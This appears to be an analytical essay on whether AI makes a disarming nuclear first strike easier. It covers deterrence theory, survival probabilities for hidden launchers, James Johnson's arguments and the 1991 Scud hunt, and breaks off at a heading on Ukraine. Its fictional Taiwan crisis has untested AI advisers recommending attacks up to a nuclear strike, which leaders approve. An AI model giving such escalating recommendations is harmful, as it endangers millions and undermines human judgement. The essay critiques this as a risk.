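# Whether AI weakens nuclear deterrence by making a successful first strike easier

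## Why a nuclear first strike is hard and how its success is measured

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the state making it can still retaliate after being attacked. A state that could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike would have little to fear from retaliation, so the nuclear powers bury missiles under concrete, move them on trucks and send them to sea in submarines.

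A *first strike* is a nuclear or conventional attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent uses them. It is a *disarming strike* if it leaves the opponent unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return. *Second-strike capability* is the ability to inflict such damage after absorbing a first strike. *Counterforce* means targeting nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than cities.

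James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies, and others argue that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens second-strike capability by helping an attacker find hidden weapons, detect preparations and believe a war will stay under control. The argument raises three separate questions: whether AI makes a disarming strike feasible, whether leaders would believe it does, and how a state that feared such a strike would react. The tools for answering these questions date largely from the late 1950s.

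### Deterrence by retaliation

In the 1950s, many Western politicians and writers thought the nuclear balance would stay stable on its own, because starting a war would be suicide once both sides had hydrogen bombs. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thought they were badly wrong. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) examined a journalist's claim that aggression would still be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the United States had only ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs. The claim assumes that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter imagined the ten bombers at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside a bomb's crater, and still estimated the chance that even one would survive such a large attack at about one in a million.

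On this view, deterrence depends on the part of a force that would survive an attack and still be able to do its job. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles, all of which a force must clear to retaliate. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents; survive the attack; make the decision to retaliate and communicate it; reach enemy territory; get past fighters and missile defences; and destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. The attacker can study the defender's performance at each hurdle for years and choose a favourable time to attack.

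Wohlstetter also asked how much damage counts as "unacceptable". The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. Disorganized retaliation that did less harm than that might not deter a leader who expected waiting to bring disaster, such as defeat in a smaller war, revolt in a satellite state or an American attack. For such a leader, striking first could be "the smaller risk".

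The economist Thomas Schelling examined that last fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), asking whether two sides that both prefer peace could still reason their way into war. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, and whoever fires first survives. If surprise gives no advantage, this chain of suspicion has no basis.

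This led Schelling to distinguish a balance of terror from a stable balance. If each side can destroy the other only by striking first, both have a reason to hurry, like gunfighters in a Western. The balance is stable if each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, so that neither needs to hurry. Counting weapons is therefore misleading, because 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Schelling even thought the United States might benefit if the Soviet Union had missile submarines that nobody could find, because Soviet leaders would then not have to fear losing those missiles unless they fired first.

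*First-strike stability* is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats it as the core of strategic stability: if both sides want to avoid war, neither feels pressure to pre-empt. Analysts at RAND have also treated it as the likelihood that nobody launches a nuclear first strike over some period, such as the next hundred years.

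### How nuclear forces survive, and three ways to defeat them

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them, and having many of them in several forms. The United States has kept land-based missiles, submarines and heavy bombers since the early 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks. American politicians judged that their own public would not accept this.

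A missile silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground. Its location is known, so the missile inside survives only if the concrete withstands the attack or the crew launches before the incoming warhead lands. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 International Security policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimated that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Most of the increase came from better guidance. The other protection is a fast launch. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, ready to fire within minutes of a presidential order, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*.

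Bombers on a runway are easy to destroy, so they survive by taking off on warning. Unlike missiles, they can be called back after launch. Air Force figures gave 31 flying hours per bomber in a month of 732 hours, or about 4 per cent of the time. Wohlstetter doubted the popular belief that a third of the American bomber force was always in the air.

A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. It has almost no armour against a nuclear blast, so it depends on moving and on hiding under netting or bridges or in tunnels. Ballistic missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles, also depend on concealment, but they have an ocean to hide in. An enemy who knows exactly where a launcher or submarine is can easily destroy it. The submarine's weakness is communication. Wohlstetter noted as early as 1958 that mobile forces of every kind would have "severe problems"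 receiving the order to fire, since an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the communication centres that send them.

An attacker can thus aim at more than the weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that also publishes research on global risks, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three routes to a successful first strike. The attacker can find and destroy the whole arsenal. It can disable the nuclear command network, which includes the warning sensors, command posts and communications that leaders use to decide on a nuclear strike and order it. Or it can build missile defences strong enough to stop whatever the victim still launches. These routes correspond to the second, third and fifth of Wohlstetter's hurdles.

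An attacker can combine these routes. Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that the better a state's missile defence, the less thorough its first strike has to be. Cutting communications also reduces how much the strike must destroy, since a submarine that never receives the order to launch is effectively out of action for a time. But the attacker has to carry out its chosen combination against silos, launchers and submarines at once. If it destroyed the silos and waited a day to look for the submarines, the victim could use that day to retaliate.

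### The odds of destroying every weapon

The claim that AI "lowers the threshold" for a first strike can mean that a strike becomes more likely to succeed, because sensors improve or weapons become more accurate. It can also mean that leaders become willing to try at lower odds than they would once have accepted, perhaps because the stakes have changed or because they misjudge the odds. Horowitz describes a pattern in which users at first overestimate a new technology's effectiveness and later sometimes underestimate it. An overconfident leader could attempt a strike even if AI had not made it more likely to succeed.

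If a defender has 66 hidden weapons and the attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that none survives is p^66. As a rough real-world comparison, 66 is half of the 132 road-mobile launchers of intercontinental range that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists: 104 for the DF-31A and DF-31AG missiles and 28 for the DF-41.

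| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that none of 66 survives | Average survivors out of 66 | Chance that none of 132 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.4% | 3.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 51.5% | 0.66 | 26.5% |
| 0.999 | 93.6% | 0.07 | 87.6% |

No military has come near being able to find and hit 95 per cent of an enemy's launchers, and an attacker who could would still fail to hit all 66 about 29 times out of 30. A 90 per cent chance of hitting them all requires a p of about 0.998. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the chance of total success only to about one in a thousand, so small gains matter far more when p is already close to 1.

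China's mobile launchers are also only some of the targets. The same table lists 320 launchers for the silo-based DF-31B and 72 missiles on six submarines. But Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think that China stores nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads apart from the launchers. An attacker who struck without warning might therefore destroy much of the arsenal by hitting the storage sites. Fewer warheads would be left there once a crisis began and crews fetched them.

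Numbers also protect a force because the attacker has to add missiles faster than the defender does. Schelling worked this out for missiles in known positions. Suppose that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target and that the defender wants 100 missiles left for retaliation. If the defender starts with 200, the attacker needs just over 200 to push the survivors below 100. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. Each time the defender doubles its force, the attacker must multiply its own by three or four. Schelling concluded that a treaty allowing more missiles could be more stable than one allowing fewer.

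Extra warheads help against silos. If one shot has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two independent shots have a 99 per cent chance. Against 200 silos, two shots at each would still leave two survivors on average and only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. A third warhead per silo raises that chance to 82 per cent. Lieber and Press judged that plausible strikes could eliminate an arsenal of that size, and these figures support that judgement if the attacker has enough warheads. Extra warheads achieve nothing against a hidden launcher if they are aimed at a place it has left, so the attacker's p against hidden weapons depends mainly on the quality of the search.

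This calculation assumes that each hit or miss is independent of the others, which would not be true in a real search. If the attacker uses one method to find every launcher, such as one radar constellation feeding one recognition program, whatever defeats the method for one launcher may defeat it for many. In the extreme case, a method has a 95 per cent chance of revealing every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of revealing none. The average p is still 0.95, but the chance of total success rises from 3.4 per cent to 95 per cent, and the chance of total failure rises from practically nil to 5 per cent. In a milder case, p is equally likely to be 0.999 or 0.901, depending on whether the defender has found a good countermeasure. The average is again 0.95, and the attacker destroys every launcher about 47 per cent of the time.

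Shared error makes destroying the whole force much more plausible than p^66 suggests, because that figure assumes errors are independent. A low value of p^66 should therefore reassure no one. Shared error also means that the whole attack depends on the attacker's judgement that one method will work against this opponent on this day, which can be tested only in part before launch. If the defender has a single secret decoy technique, it may save the whole force.

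Whether a strike succeeds also depends on its aim. *Damage limitation* is the aim of reducing the retaliation one would suffer, without expecting to prevent all of it. With p at 0.95 and independent hits, the attacker has a 58 per cent chance of leaving three or fewer of 66 weapons, and an 89 per cent chance of leaving five or fewer. By most leaders' standards this fails as a disarming strike, but it is a large achievement as damage limitation. How large depends on which weapons survive. A surviving launcher may carry only one warhead, whereas a single submarine can carry as many as 200, by Winter-Levy's figure, and its escape would deny the attacker "any meaningful notion of victory".

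### The prize that would justify an unprovoked strike

How good do the odds have to be? The finance scholar David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula, as a point of contrast for a model of the race to build advanced AI. Let π be the probability that a first strike succeeds, V the value of the prize if it does, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of mounting the attack. The expected result of striking is πV − (1 − π)D − I. Waiting keeps the peace and is worth zero. Setting the two equal gives the break-even prize:

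V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

This calculation uses the probabilities from the table and omits the cost of the attack, which is small compared with the other terms. If the attacker destroys each of the 66 weapons with probability 0.95, the probability of destroying all of them, π, is 0.034, and the prize has to be worth about 28 times the damage from retaliation. At 0.99, π is 0.515 and the prize need only be worth 0.94 times the damage. At 0.999, the prize need only be worth 0.07 times the damage.

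If D is the loss of several large cities, it is hard to name a political gain worth 0.94 times D, let alone 28 times. This is the usual reason nuclear powers do not attack each other out of the blue. The last figure is less reassuring, because a leader who trusted a π of 0.936 might think some gains justified the risk, such as permanent freedom from a hostile rival's threats.

The formula crudely assumes that the attacker suffers the same loss, D, whether one missile survives or sixty. A fuller version would let D shrink as fewer missiles survive, which would lower the break-even prize and account for damage limitation. The formula also treats leaders as risk-neutral, willing to risk losing their capital whenever the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. Most would demand far better terms. Finally, the value of π that a leader uses is only what the leader believes it to be. If an adviser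 reports 0.94 and the true value is 0.5, the leader will get the wrong answer even with correct arithmetic.

### The crisis case

The formula compares a strike with peace. In a crisis peace may not be on offer, and the comparison changes. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, set it out in a talk to the American Economic Association. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, had each side choose between striking and waiting, where waiting carries a probability q that the other side strikes first. A leader compares the outcome of striking first with a gamble between no war and being struck. Striking becomes the better choice when q rises above what Ellsberg called the critical risk:

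critical risk = (no war − strike first) / (no war − struck first)

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the risk of being attacked changes the decision to strike first. Suppose no war is worth 0 and being struck first is worth −100. A completely successful first strike is also worth 0, because there is no prize for winning. An incomplete one is worth −60, because the enemy retaliates with only part of its force. A strike with a 3.4 per cent chance of complete success then has an expected value of about −58, so it is better than waiting if the chance of being attacked exceeds 58 per cent. In peacetime, with no risk of attack, the same strike would need a prize of about 1,700 to be worthwhile. If the chance of complete success rises to 51.5 per cent, striking is better than waiting once the chance of being attacked exceeds 29 per cent.

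A first strike need not disarm the enemy to appeal to a leader who thinks war is coming. Suppose that it never does so but cuts the retaliation from −60 to −20. The critical risk is then 20 per cent, lower than for the coin-toss disarming strike. Limiting the damage may be reason enough for such a leader to go first, so improvements in search matter even when they leave p far below 0.99. Those improvements have almost no effect on the case for an unprovoked strike.

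The decision then depends on q, which in turn depends on what the other side fears. Ellsberg's example was the American plan to put unprotected missiles in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet forces. The missiles would strengthen an American first strike considerably but add little to retaliation, because a surprise attack would destroy most of them. American leaders would have more to gain by striking first, so they would look more dangerous to Moscow, and Soviet leaders would have more to lose by waiting. Both sides' critical risks would fall. Submarines and other survivable weapons have the opposite effect. If a first strike barely reduces the retaliation, the critical risk approaches 100 per cent, and a leader would do better to wait even when almost certain of being attacked.

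Schelling had expected mutual fear to grow in steps as each side's suspicion added to the other's. He found instead that two calculating players who know the basic probabilities don't slide gradually towards war, but either hold back or attack depending on whether the risk passes a threshold. In one of his examples, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking through error or irrationality, both take this into account and hold back. If that chance is above 50 per cent for either side, both attack at once.

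The slide toward war appears in Schelling's model when he adds a warning system that makes mistakes. A side that grows more afraid of surprise will demand less evidence before it responds, so it becomes more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival sees this and demands less evidence too. Each side's chance of attacking then rises with the other's, even though neither has decided on war. Horowitz expects AI's effect here to depend on how much a state trusts its second-strike forces. A state that trusts them can keep people in charge of warning and launch and take its time, while one that doubts them has a motive to hand more of the work to fast, poorly tested machines.

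## James Johnson's argument about warning, targeting and confidence

James Johnson, who has taught at the University of Aberdeen, sets out the dangers of AI for nuclear deterrence in a series of articles and in the book *AI and the bomb* (2023), whose chapter titles echo those of the articles. The part of the argument that concerns a first strike has five steps:

1. AI improves warning and surveillance, so a state sees more of what its rival's forces are doing.
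2. Hidden weapons, such as mobile launchers and submarines, become easier to find and destroy.
3. The stronger side grows confident that it could pre-empt an attack and control the escalation that followed.
4. The weaker side fears losing its weapons before it can use them.
5. The threshold for a first strike falls.

Johnson asserts four of these steps directly in his articles. The step about confidence is a paraphrase that combines claims from separate articles. The argument depends heavily on this step, because a state that could find its rival's weapons but doubted it could control the result would have little reason to attack.

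### From surveillance to targeting

Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, describes three uses of AI in surveillance. Drones that process their own sensor data could patrol places too remote or dangerous for crews and alert commanders when missile launchers move. Algorithms could search large volumes of secret and public intelligence for patterns. Commanders could then use the results to anticipate an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike and pre-empt it more quickly. This last use links warning to attack, because the threatened state can use the same image of launchers leaving their garrison both as a warning and to target them.

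Johnson's main example for targeting, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is the drone swarm, a large group of cheap autonomous drones that coordinate with each other. A swarm could look for launchers and their command posts, jam or destroy air defences to clear a path for missiles, carry weapons itself, or hunt for submarines. AI could also help with the delay between finding a launcher and hitting it, since a fast, manoeuvrable hypersonic missile might receive a new position in flight and arrive before the launcher had driven away. Another of Johnson's articles, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, adds sensor fusion, which combines data from different sensors into one estimate of where a target is. Johnson argues that together these tools could make the hunt for mobile nuclear weapons "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before".

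Many of these attacks would use conventional weapons. A leader might be more willing to order a conventional attack on nuclear launchers than a nuclear one, and might do so during a war that began over something else.

Johnson's articles do not estimate how many launchers a swarm would find. Suppose AI raised the chance of destroying each of 66 hidden launchers from 50 to 80 per cent. That would be a remarkable military advance, but about 13 launchers would still survive on average. Launchers could therefore become easier to target without the country losing a secure second-strike capability. Johnson also reports that experts disagree about whether drones could track submarines at all.

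### Confidence that a war will stay under control

The step about confidence in Johnson's argument depends on three claims, the first of which is about targeting. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), Johnson describes "increased optimism" about finding, tracking and destroying another state's nuclear forces as inherently destabilising, especially when one side is much stronger.

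Johnson makes the claim about escalation in a different article, *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, where he warns of overconfidence in the ability of AI systems "to predict escalation and gauge intentions". This overconfidence "could embolden a state" to consider provocative acts it would otherwise have thought too risky. Johnson attributes the overconfidence to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The passage does not discuss better warning or better targeting.

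Johnson's third claim, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, is that American and Chinese strategists already assume they can control escalation. Chinese analysts tend to think a conventional war would stay conventional, partly because of China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but they doubt that anyone could limit a nuclear war once it began. American analysts worry more than Chinese analysts that a conventional war would turn nuclear, but less about controlling it afterwards. Both sides' confidence comes from military doctrine and would exist without AI.

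Johnson comes closest to linking prediction with a successful first strike in the article on delegating decisions. He suggests that AI systems able to predict a rival's production, deployment and use of nuclear forces might, in the extreme, "make future nuclear war winnable". The step about confidence is a different claim because it concerns what leaders would believe rather than what AI might make possible.

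Joining the claims is reasonable up to a point. A leader who thinks that AI has located every enemy launcher may conclude that the enemy will have nothing left to escalate with. If a few launchers might survive, however, the leader also has to judge what their crews would do, which requires evidence about their intentions as well as the launchers' locations.

Automation bias, as Johnson describes it, might give leaders the second kind without good reason. Psychologists have found that people are slow to trust an algorithm, but trust it more as it proves reliable and may keep trusting it after it starts making mistakes. US Army investigators found that automation bias contributed to incidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence crews fired on friendly aircraft. Keeping a person involved does not reliably help, because people who share a task with a machine tend to put in less effort, much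 as they do in a group. Training has reduced some of these errors.

Commanders who come to trust an AI tool in conventional combat could keep trusting it in a nuclear crisis, without noticing that its record is no longer relevant. Johnson describes RAID, a program from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that was designed to predict an enemy force's movements up to five hours ahead. In early tests between 2004 and 2008, it was faster and more accurate than human planners. Ground combat provides many examples to learn from, but there are almost none from nuclear war, and Johnson notes that designers would have to train a nuclear warning system almost entirely on simulated data.

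### Machine speed and the loss of control

Elsewhere Johnson argues that AI would take control away from commanders. Weapons that react at machine speed could make combat too fast for people to follow, let alone direct. In the extreme, commanders might lose control of how a war starts, proceeds and ends. Johnson compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. Financial authorities can impose fail-safe rules on every trader, but no authority can do the same for states at war.

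This can be reconciled with the step about confidence if leaders think they have more control than they do. They decide whether to attack based on their own estimate of the chance of keeping it limited, which may be too high. Suppose a leader values a successful limited attack at 10 and an uncontrolled war at −100. The attack looks worthwhile if the chance of keeping it limited is above about 91 per cent. A leader who believes the chance is 95 per cent expects a gain of 4.5 and attacks. If fast-moving machines have cut the true chance to 70 per cent, the expected result is actually a loss of 23.

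If the leader knew the true chance, machine speed would be a reason to hold back. Johnson allows for this, writing that uncertainty about an opponent's AI might make a state more cautious in a crisis. Machine speed therefore makes an attack more likely only when it takes away control without the leader noticing. Automation bias could keep the leader from noticing, and so could a run of peacetime exercises in which nothing went wrong. Experiments can test whether leaders and military officers become overconfident when AI advises them.

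### The weaker side and inadvertent escalation

The weaker side can come to fear being disarmed even if the stronger side has no plan to do so. Johnson develops this point from the political scientist Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side does something that it did not expect the other side to see as escalatory. Posen traced it to three causes, and Johnson argues that AI could make each of them worse.

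One cause is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Johnson's example is American underwater drones programmed to threaten only China's attack submarines, which do not carry nuclear missiles. Chinese commanders could not be sure of the programming. With few ballistic missile submarines to lose, they might conclude that the drones were hunting those as well.

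Posen's second cause is the fog of war, commanders' confusion about what an enemy is doing. Johnson expects AI to make this worse through deepfakes, automated accounts and more information than anyone can check. In 2017, fake mobile and social media alerts ordered American military families to leave South Korea. A similar message during a crisis could look like preparation for war, no matter who sent it. Johnson calls escalation "catalytic" when a third party starts it. In one hypothetical case, terrorists plant false satellite images showing one state's nuclear launchers on the move, and its rival reacts as if an attack were coming.

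The third cause is offensive doctrine. Armed forces that plan to win quickly will want to hit command centres, radars and missiles early. China uses some of the same systems for conventional and nuclear forces, so Chinese leaders might mistake an American attack meant to win a conventional war for the start of a disarming strike.

Johnson also borrows the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, a Cold War nuclear strategist who divided the path from crisis to all-out war into 44 rungs. New weapons have no agreed place on the ladder. When China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, it described the drone as a hazard to shipping, while the United States called the seizure unlawful. China returned the drone after days of argument. The incident illustrates Johnson's point about unclear thresholds, but it also shows that two governments can disagree about a threshold and still settle the dispute.

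Johnson writes that a state that fears for its nuclear weapons could raise its alert level, build more weapons, drop a pledge not to use them first, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. The state might also automate its retaliation. The most extreme response is to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, under what Johnson calls "use it or lose it" pressure.

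That phrase leaves out what happens after the weapons are used, which affects Ellsberg's critical risk, the chance of being attacked above which striking first is better than waiting. Suppose the weaker state values no war at 0 and being struck first at −100. If it fires first, its much stronger enemy still retaliates with most of its arsenal, so striking first is worth perhaps −90. The critical risk is then 90 per cent, so even a state with highly vulnerable weapons does better to wait unless it is nearly certain of being attacked.

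Two further assumptions make the pressure more plausible. First, the weaker state might hope to stop the war by using only a few weapons. If this has an even chance of success, success is worth −20, and failure is as bad as being struck first, then striking first is worth −60 and the critical risk falls to 60 per cent. Second, the state might face a serious loss even without a nuclear war, such as defeat over Taiwan or the fall of its government. If backing down is worth −40, the critical risk falls further, to 33 per cent. Johnson also draws on prospect theory, which holds that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, to explain why a state might gamble in this way.

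AI changes only some of these numbers. It could make being struck first seem more likely and more damaging, but how much a state would lose by backing down depends on politics. The act that becomes more likely also differs from the disarming strike that the stronger side might contemplate. A weaker state that fires a few nuclear missiles at an airbase to stop a war is using nuclear weapons first, but has no hope of disarming its enemy. The "threshold for a first strike" in Johnson's argument covers both acts, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the other.

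### Johnson's qualifications

Johnson repeatedly says that AI alone is unlikely to be a "game changer". It adds to the effects of missiles, sensors and cyberweapons that were already making war faster. He writes that these trends would probably have occurred without AI.

A second qualification is that AI's effect depends at least as much on what states think it can do as on what it does. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that Chinese and Russian strategists' view of American intentions would matter far more than proof that AI could find their mobile missiles. These strategists tend to read hostile intent into American capabilities and to assume that future ones will threaten them. American reassurances would not settle the matter, since the United States has prepared for decades to attack mobile missiles.

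Some of Johnson's evidence supports this. Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate figures for budgets and deployments. Johnson likens their discussion to Soviet worries about a "missile gap" during the Cold War. Poor information also increased Soviet fears through VRYAN, a computer program meant to detect preparations for an American attack. But analysts' publications are indirect evidence of what leaders believe, and even weaker evidence of what they would do in a crisis.

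The third qualification is that better information could make war less likely. In the 2022 essay, Johnson says that AI could give commanders a clearer picture and more time to decide. It could also help launch vehicles keep working under jamming or cyberattack, which would strengthen a state's ability to retaliate. The 2021 article on inadvertent escalation gives the example of better warning sensors, which could help Beijing tell a conventional missile from a nuclear one and so avoid mistaking a limited attack for a disarming strike.

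Johnson had earlier thought better intelligence was unlikely to have a stabilising effect, because that would require equal access to the intelligence, shared trust in its accuracy and good intentions on all sides. These conditions seem too strict for the Chinese case. A leader benefits from learning that an incoming missile is conventional, even if the United States has better sensors and hostile aims. The conditions fit surveillance of launchers better, because in that case one side's knowledge directly endangers the other. Whether AI surveillance calms or alarms a rival therefore depends on who has it and what it observes.

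### The Taiwan "flash war"

Johnson's 2022 essay includes a fictional war between China and the United States over Taiwan in 2025, and a version of it opens the book. Each government has rushed an AI adviser into service before finishing its tests. The American system is called SPRS and the Chinese one SIAS. Neither controls nuclear weapons. The crisis unfolds in one morning:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
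| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese surveillance vessel and sinks it. |
| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations have pushed the crisis beyond what Beijing can contain. |
| 07:15 | Cyber intrusions hit American and Taiwanese military networks, and Chinese nuclear launchers start to move. |
| 07:20 | SPRS reports a major threat and recommends a show of force. |
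| 07:25 | The White House approves a flight by an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait. |
| 07:40 | After detecting heavier American military communications, SIAS raises its estimate of the threat of a pre-emptive American strike. |
| 07:45 | SIAS recommends a limited conventional attack on American forces, including the base on Guam. |
| 07:50 | Chinese leaders, afraid of being disarmed, approve the attack. |
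| 07:55 | SPRS warns Washington and recommends an immediate limited nuclear strike. |

The nuclear exchange that follows kills millions of people. Afterwards neither side can reconstruct why its adviser made the recommendations it did.

The story contains only part of the five-step argument. AI detects launchers moving, but nobody finds and destroys a hidden nuclear force. China attacks because it fears a disarming strike that the United States has not ordered. The United States then uses nuclear weapons to force China to stop, which makes sense only if Washington expects to control what happens next. In the story, mistaken fear and misplaced confidence are enough to start a nuclear war, even though AI has not made a disarming strike feasible.

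A scenario of this kind can show that a sequence of events is coherent and where someone could interrupt it. Here people approve the bomber flight, the attack on Guam and the nuclear strike, and at each point they could have refused or telephoned the other side. But the scenario cannot show how likely the sequence is. Suppose war occurs only if five judgements by people or machines all go wrong. If each has an even chance of going wrong, all five do so about 3 per cent of the time. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the figure is 59 per cent, and the scenario is consistent with either assumption. In a note to the earlier scenario about planted satellite images, Johnson acknowledges that it could end differently, for example if the accused state reassured its rival privately or someone exposed the images as false.

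The scenario also cannot isolate AI as the cause, because hardline politicians, disinformation, a sunken vessel and untested equipment all push the two countries towards war. Johnson ends the story by asking whether AI caused the war. Answering that would require running the same crisis many times, with and without the AI advisers.

### Whether the argument can fail

The steps about surveillance and targeting are claims about equipment, so field trials, wartime records and calculations can test them. If AI cannot find enough launchers and submarines, a disarming strike remains infeasible. The steps about confidence and fear could still hold, because they depend only on what leaders believe the equipment can do. A leader can trust a drone swarm that does not work, and a rival can fear it. Johnson says that the effectiveness of damage-limiting counterforce attacks matters less for inadvertent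 escalation than whether the adversary believes they would work.

Johnson's argument about leaders' beliefs could be wrong. Interviews, archives and crisis experiments might show that leaders distrust AI's advice or do not think AI threatens their weapons. They might also show that leaders are afraid but respond in ways that make a first strike harder. A government that doubts its second-strike capability can build more launchers, and Schelling calculated that the attacker then has to add missiles even faster. Over several years, the weaker side's response could therefore undo part of the advantage that caused its fear. The last step of Johnson's argument is more convincing in a crisis lasting hours, when the weaker side has no time to build anything.

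Some of Johnson's claims are harder to test. Johnson says that a state's fear for its nuclear forces would be destabilising even if the threat were not real, and that underestimating the danger from immature autonomous weapons would be severely destabilising. Uncertainty about AI may make states cautious or may tempt them to strike first. Each claim is plausible, but if war can result when states overestimate a threat, underestimate it or are uncertain about it, almost any observation will appear to support the argument. To make it testable, Johnson would have to say in advance which states would respond in which way and under what conditions.

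Johnson's broad use of "AI" also makes AI's own contribution hard to measure, though it suits a book about how technologies combine. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), an almost wholly favourable review, calls his book the most important on preventing nuclear war in recent years. The reviewer also notes that Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyberspace, space technology, GPS and 3D printing. If a satellite photographs a launcher, an algorithm recognises it and a GPS-guided missile destroys it, the algorithm's contribution is the difference between that result and what human analysts would have achieved with the same photographs and missiles.

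## Attacks on missile launchers and bombers in Iraq, Russia and Iran

No state has tried to disarm a nuclear power, but several have attacked the kinds of weapon that nuclear powers rely on. In 1991 an American-led coalition searched the Iraqi desert for mobile missile launchers. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian nuclear-capable bombers at their bases, and Israel began the first of two campaigns against Iran's launchers. The attackers in these wars could miss some targets without suffering nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, however, an attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon before the crews fired, perhaps within minutes.

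### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq's Scuds were inaccurate Soviet-designed ballistic missiles that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly farther. Iraq fired the first ones at Israel on 18 January 1991, hoping that Israel would retaliate and the Arab states would then leave the coalition. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a RAND history, reports that American planners knew of 28 fixed launchers in western Iraq and sent aircraft to attack them on the first night of the war. The aircraft hit decoys, and Iraq fired only from trucks that had already dispersed. Intelligence analysts estimated that Iraq had 36 mobile launchers, a figure that was probably too low according to a post-war Pentagon study. Because the total was uncertain, the coalition could not have known whether it had destroyed them all, even after a very successful hunt.

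Iraqi crews hid in gullies, culverts and highway underpasses, avoided sending radio signals before a launch, and put out realistic decoys, some made in East Germany. Soviet crews took as long as 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but the Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour. Coalition aircraft therefore mostly circled over suspected launch areas, waited for a missile to rise, and then tried to catch the truck before it got away. The aircraft's infrared and radar sensors could barely distinguish a launcher from any other truck. Pilots saw launchers 42 times but could identify the target well enough to release weapons only eight times.

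Even if all eight attacks had succeeded, pilots would have destroyed a launcher in only 19 per cent of the cases in which they had already seen one. The true figure was probably lower. *Scud War, Round Two*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counts 2,493 allied sorties against Scud targets. The coalition reported striking about 100 mobile launchers, nearly three times as many as analysts thought Iraq had. The US Department of Defense, citing the official Gulf War Air Power Survey, later reported that most and possibly all of them were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to the sensors. Commandos on the ground may have done better. The magazine repeats a general's account that they found nine launchers under a bridge.

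The hunt did seem to reduce how often Iraq fired. The US Department of Defense (1996) reports an average of five launches a day in the first ten days and one a day in the remaining 33, and attributes the drop to the intensity of the search. Crews who expect aircraft overhead move and fire less. But Iraq still fired 86 missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and one of the last killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks on 25 February. Slowing the launches helps against conventional missiles, because the damage depends on how many arrive. It helps far less against nuclear missiles, because a crew that fires only once in six weeks could still destroy a city.

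Better image recognition might have helped on the 34 occasions when pilots saw a launcher but could not attack it. It could not have found a launcher hidden under a bridge, and a decoy that fools a pilot might also fool a program. The Scud hunt may still be too pessimistic a guide to how a hunt for nuclear weapons would go. The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in 2014 that an attacker hunting nuclear weapons would have better intelligence and much more at stake. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites their argument and treats the attacks of June 2025 as closer examples.

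### Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases

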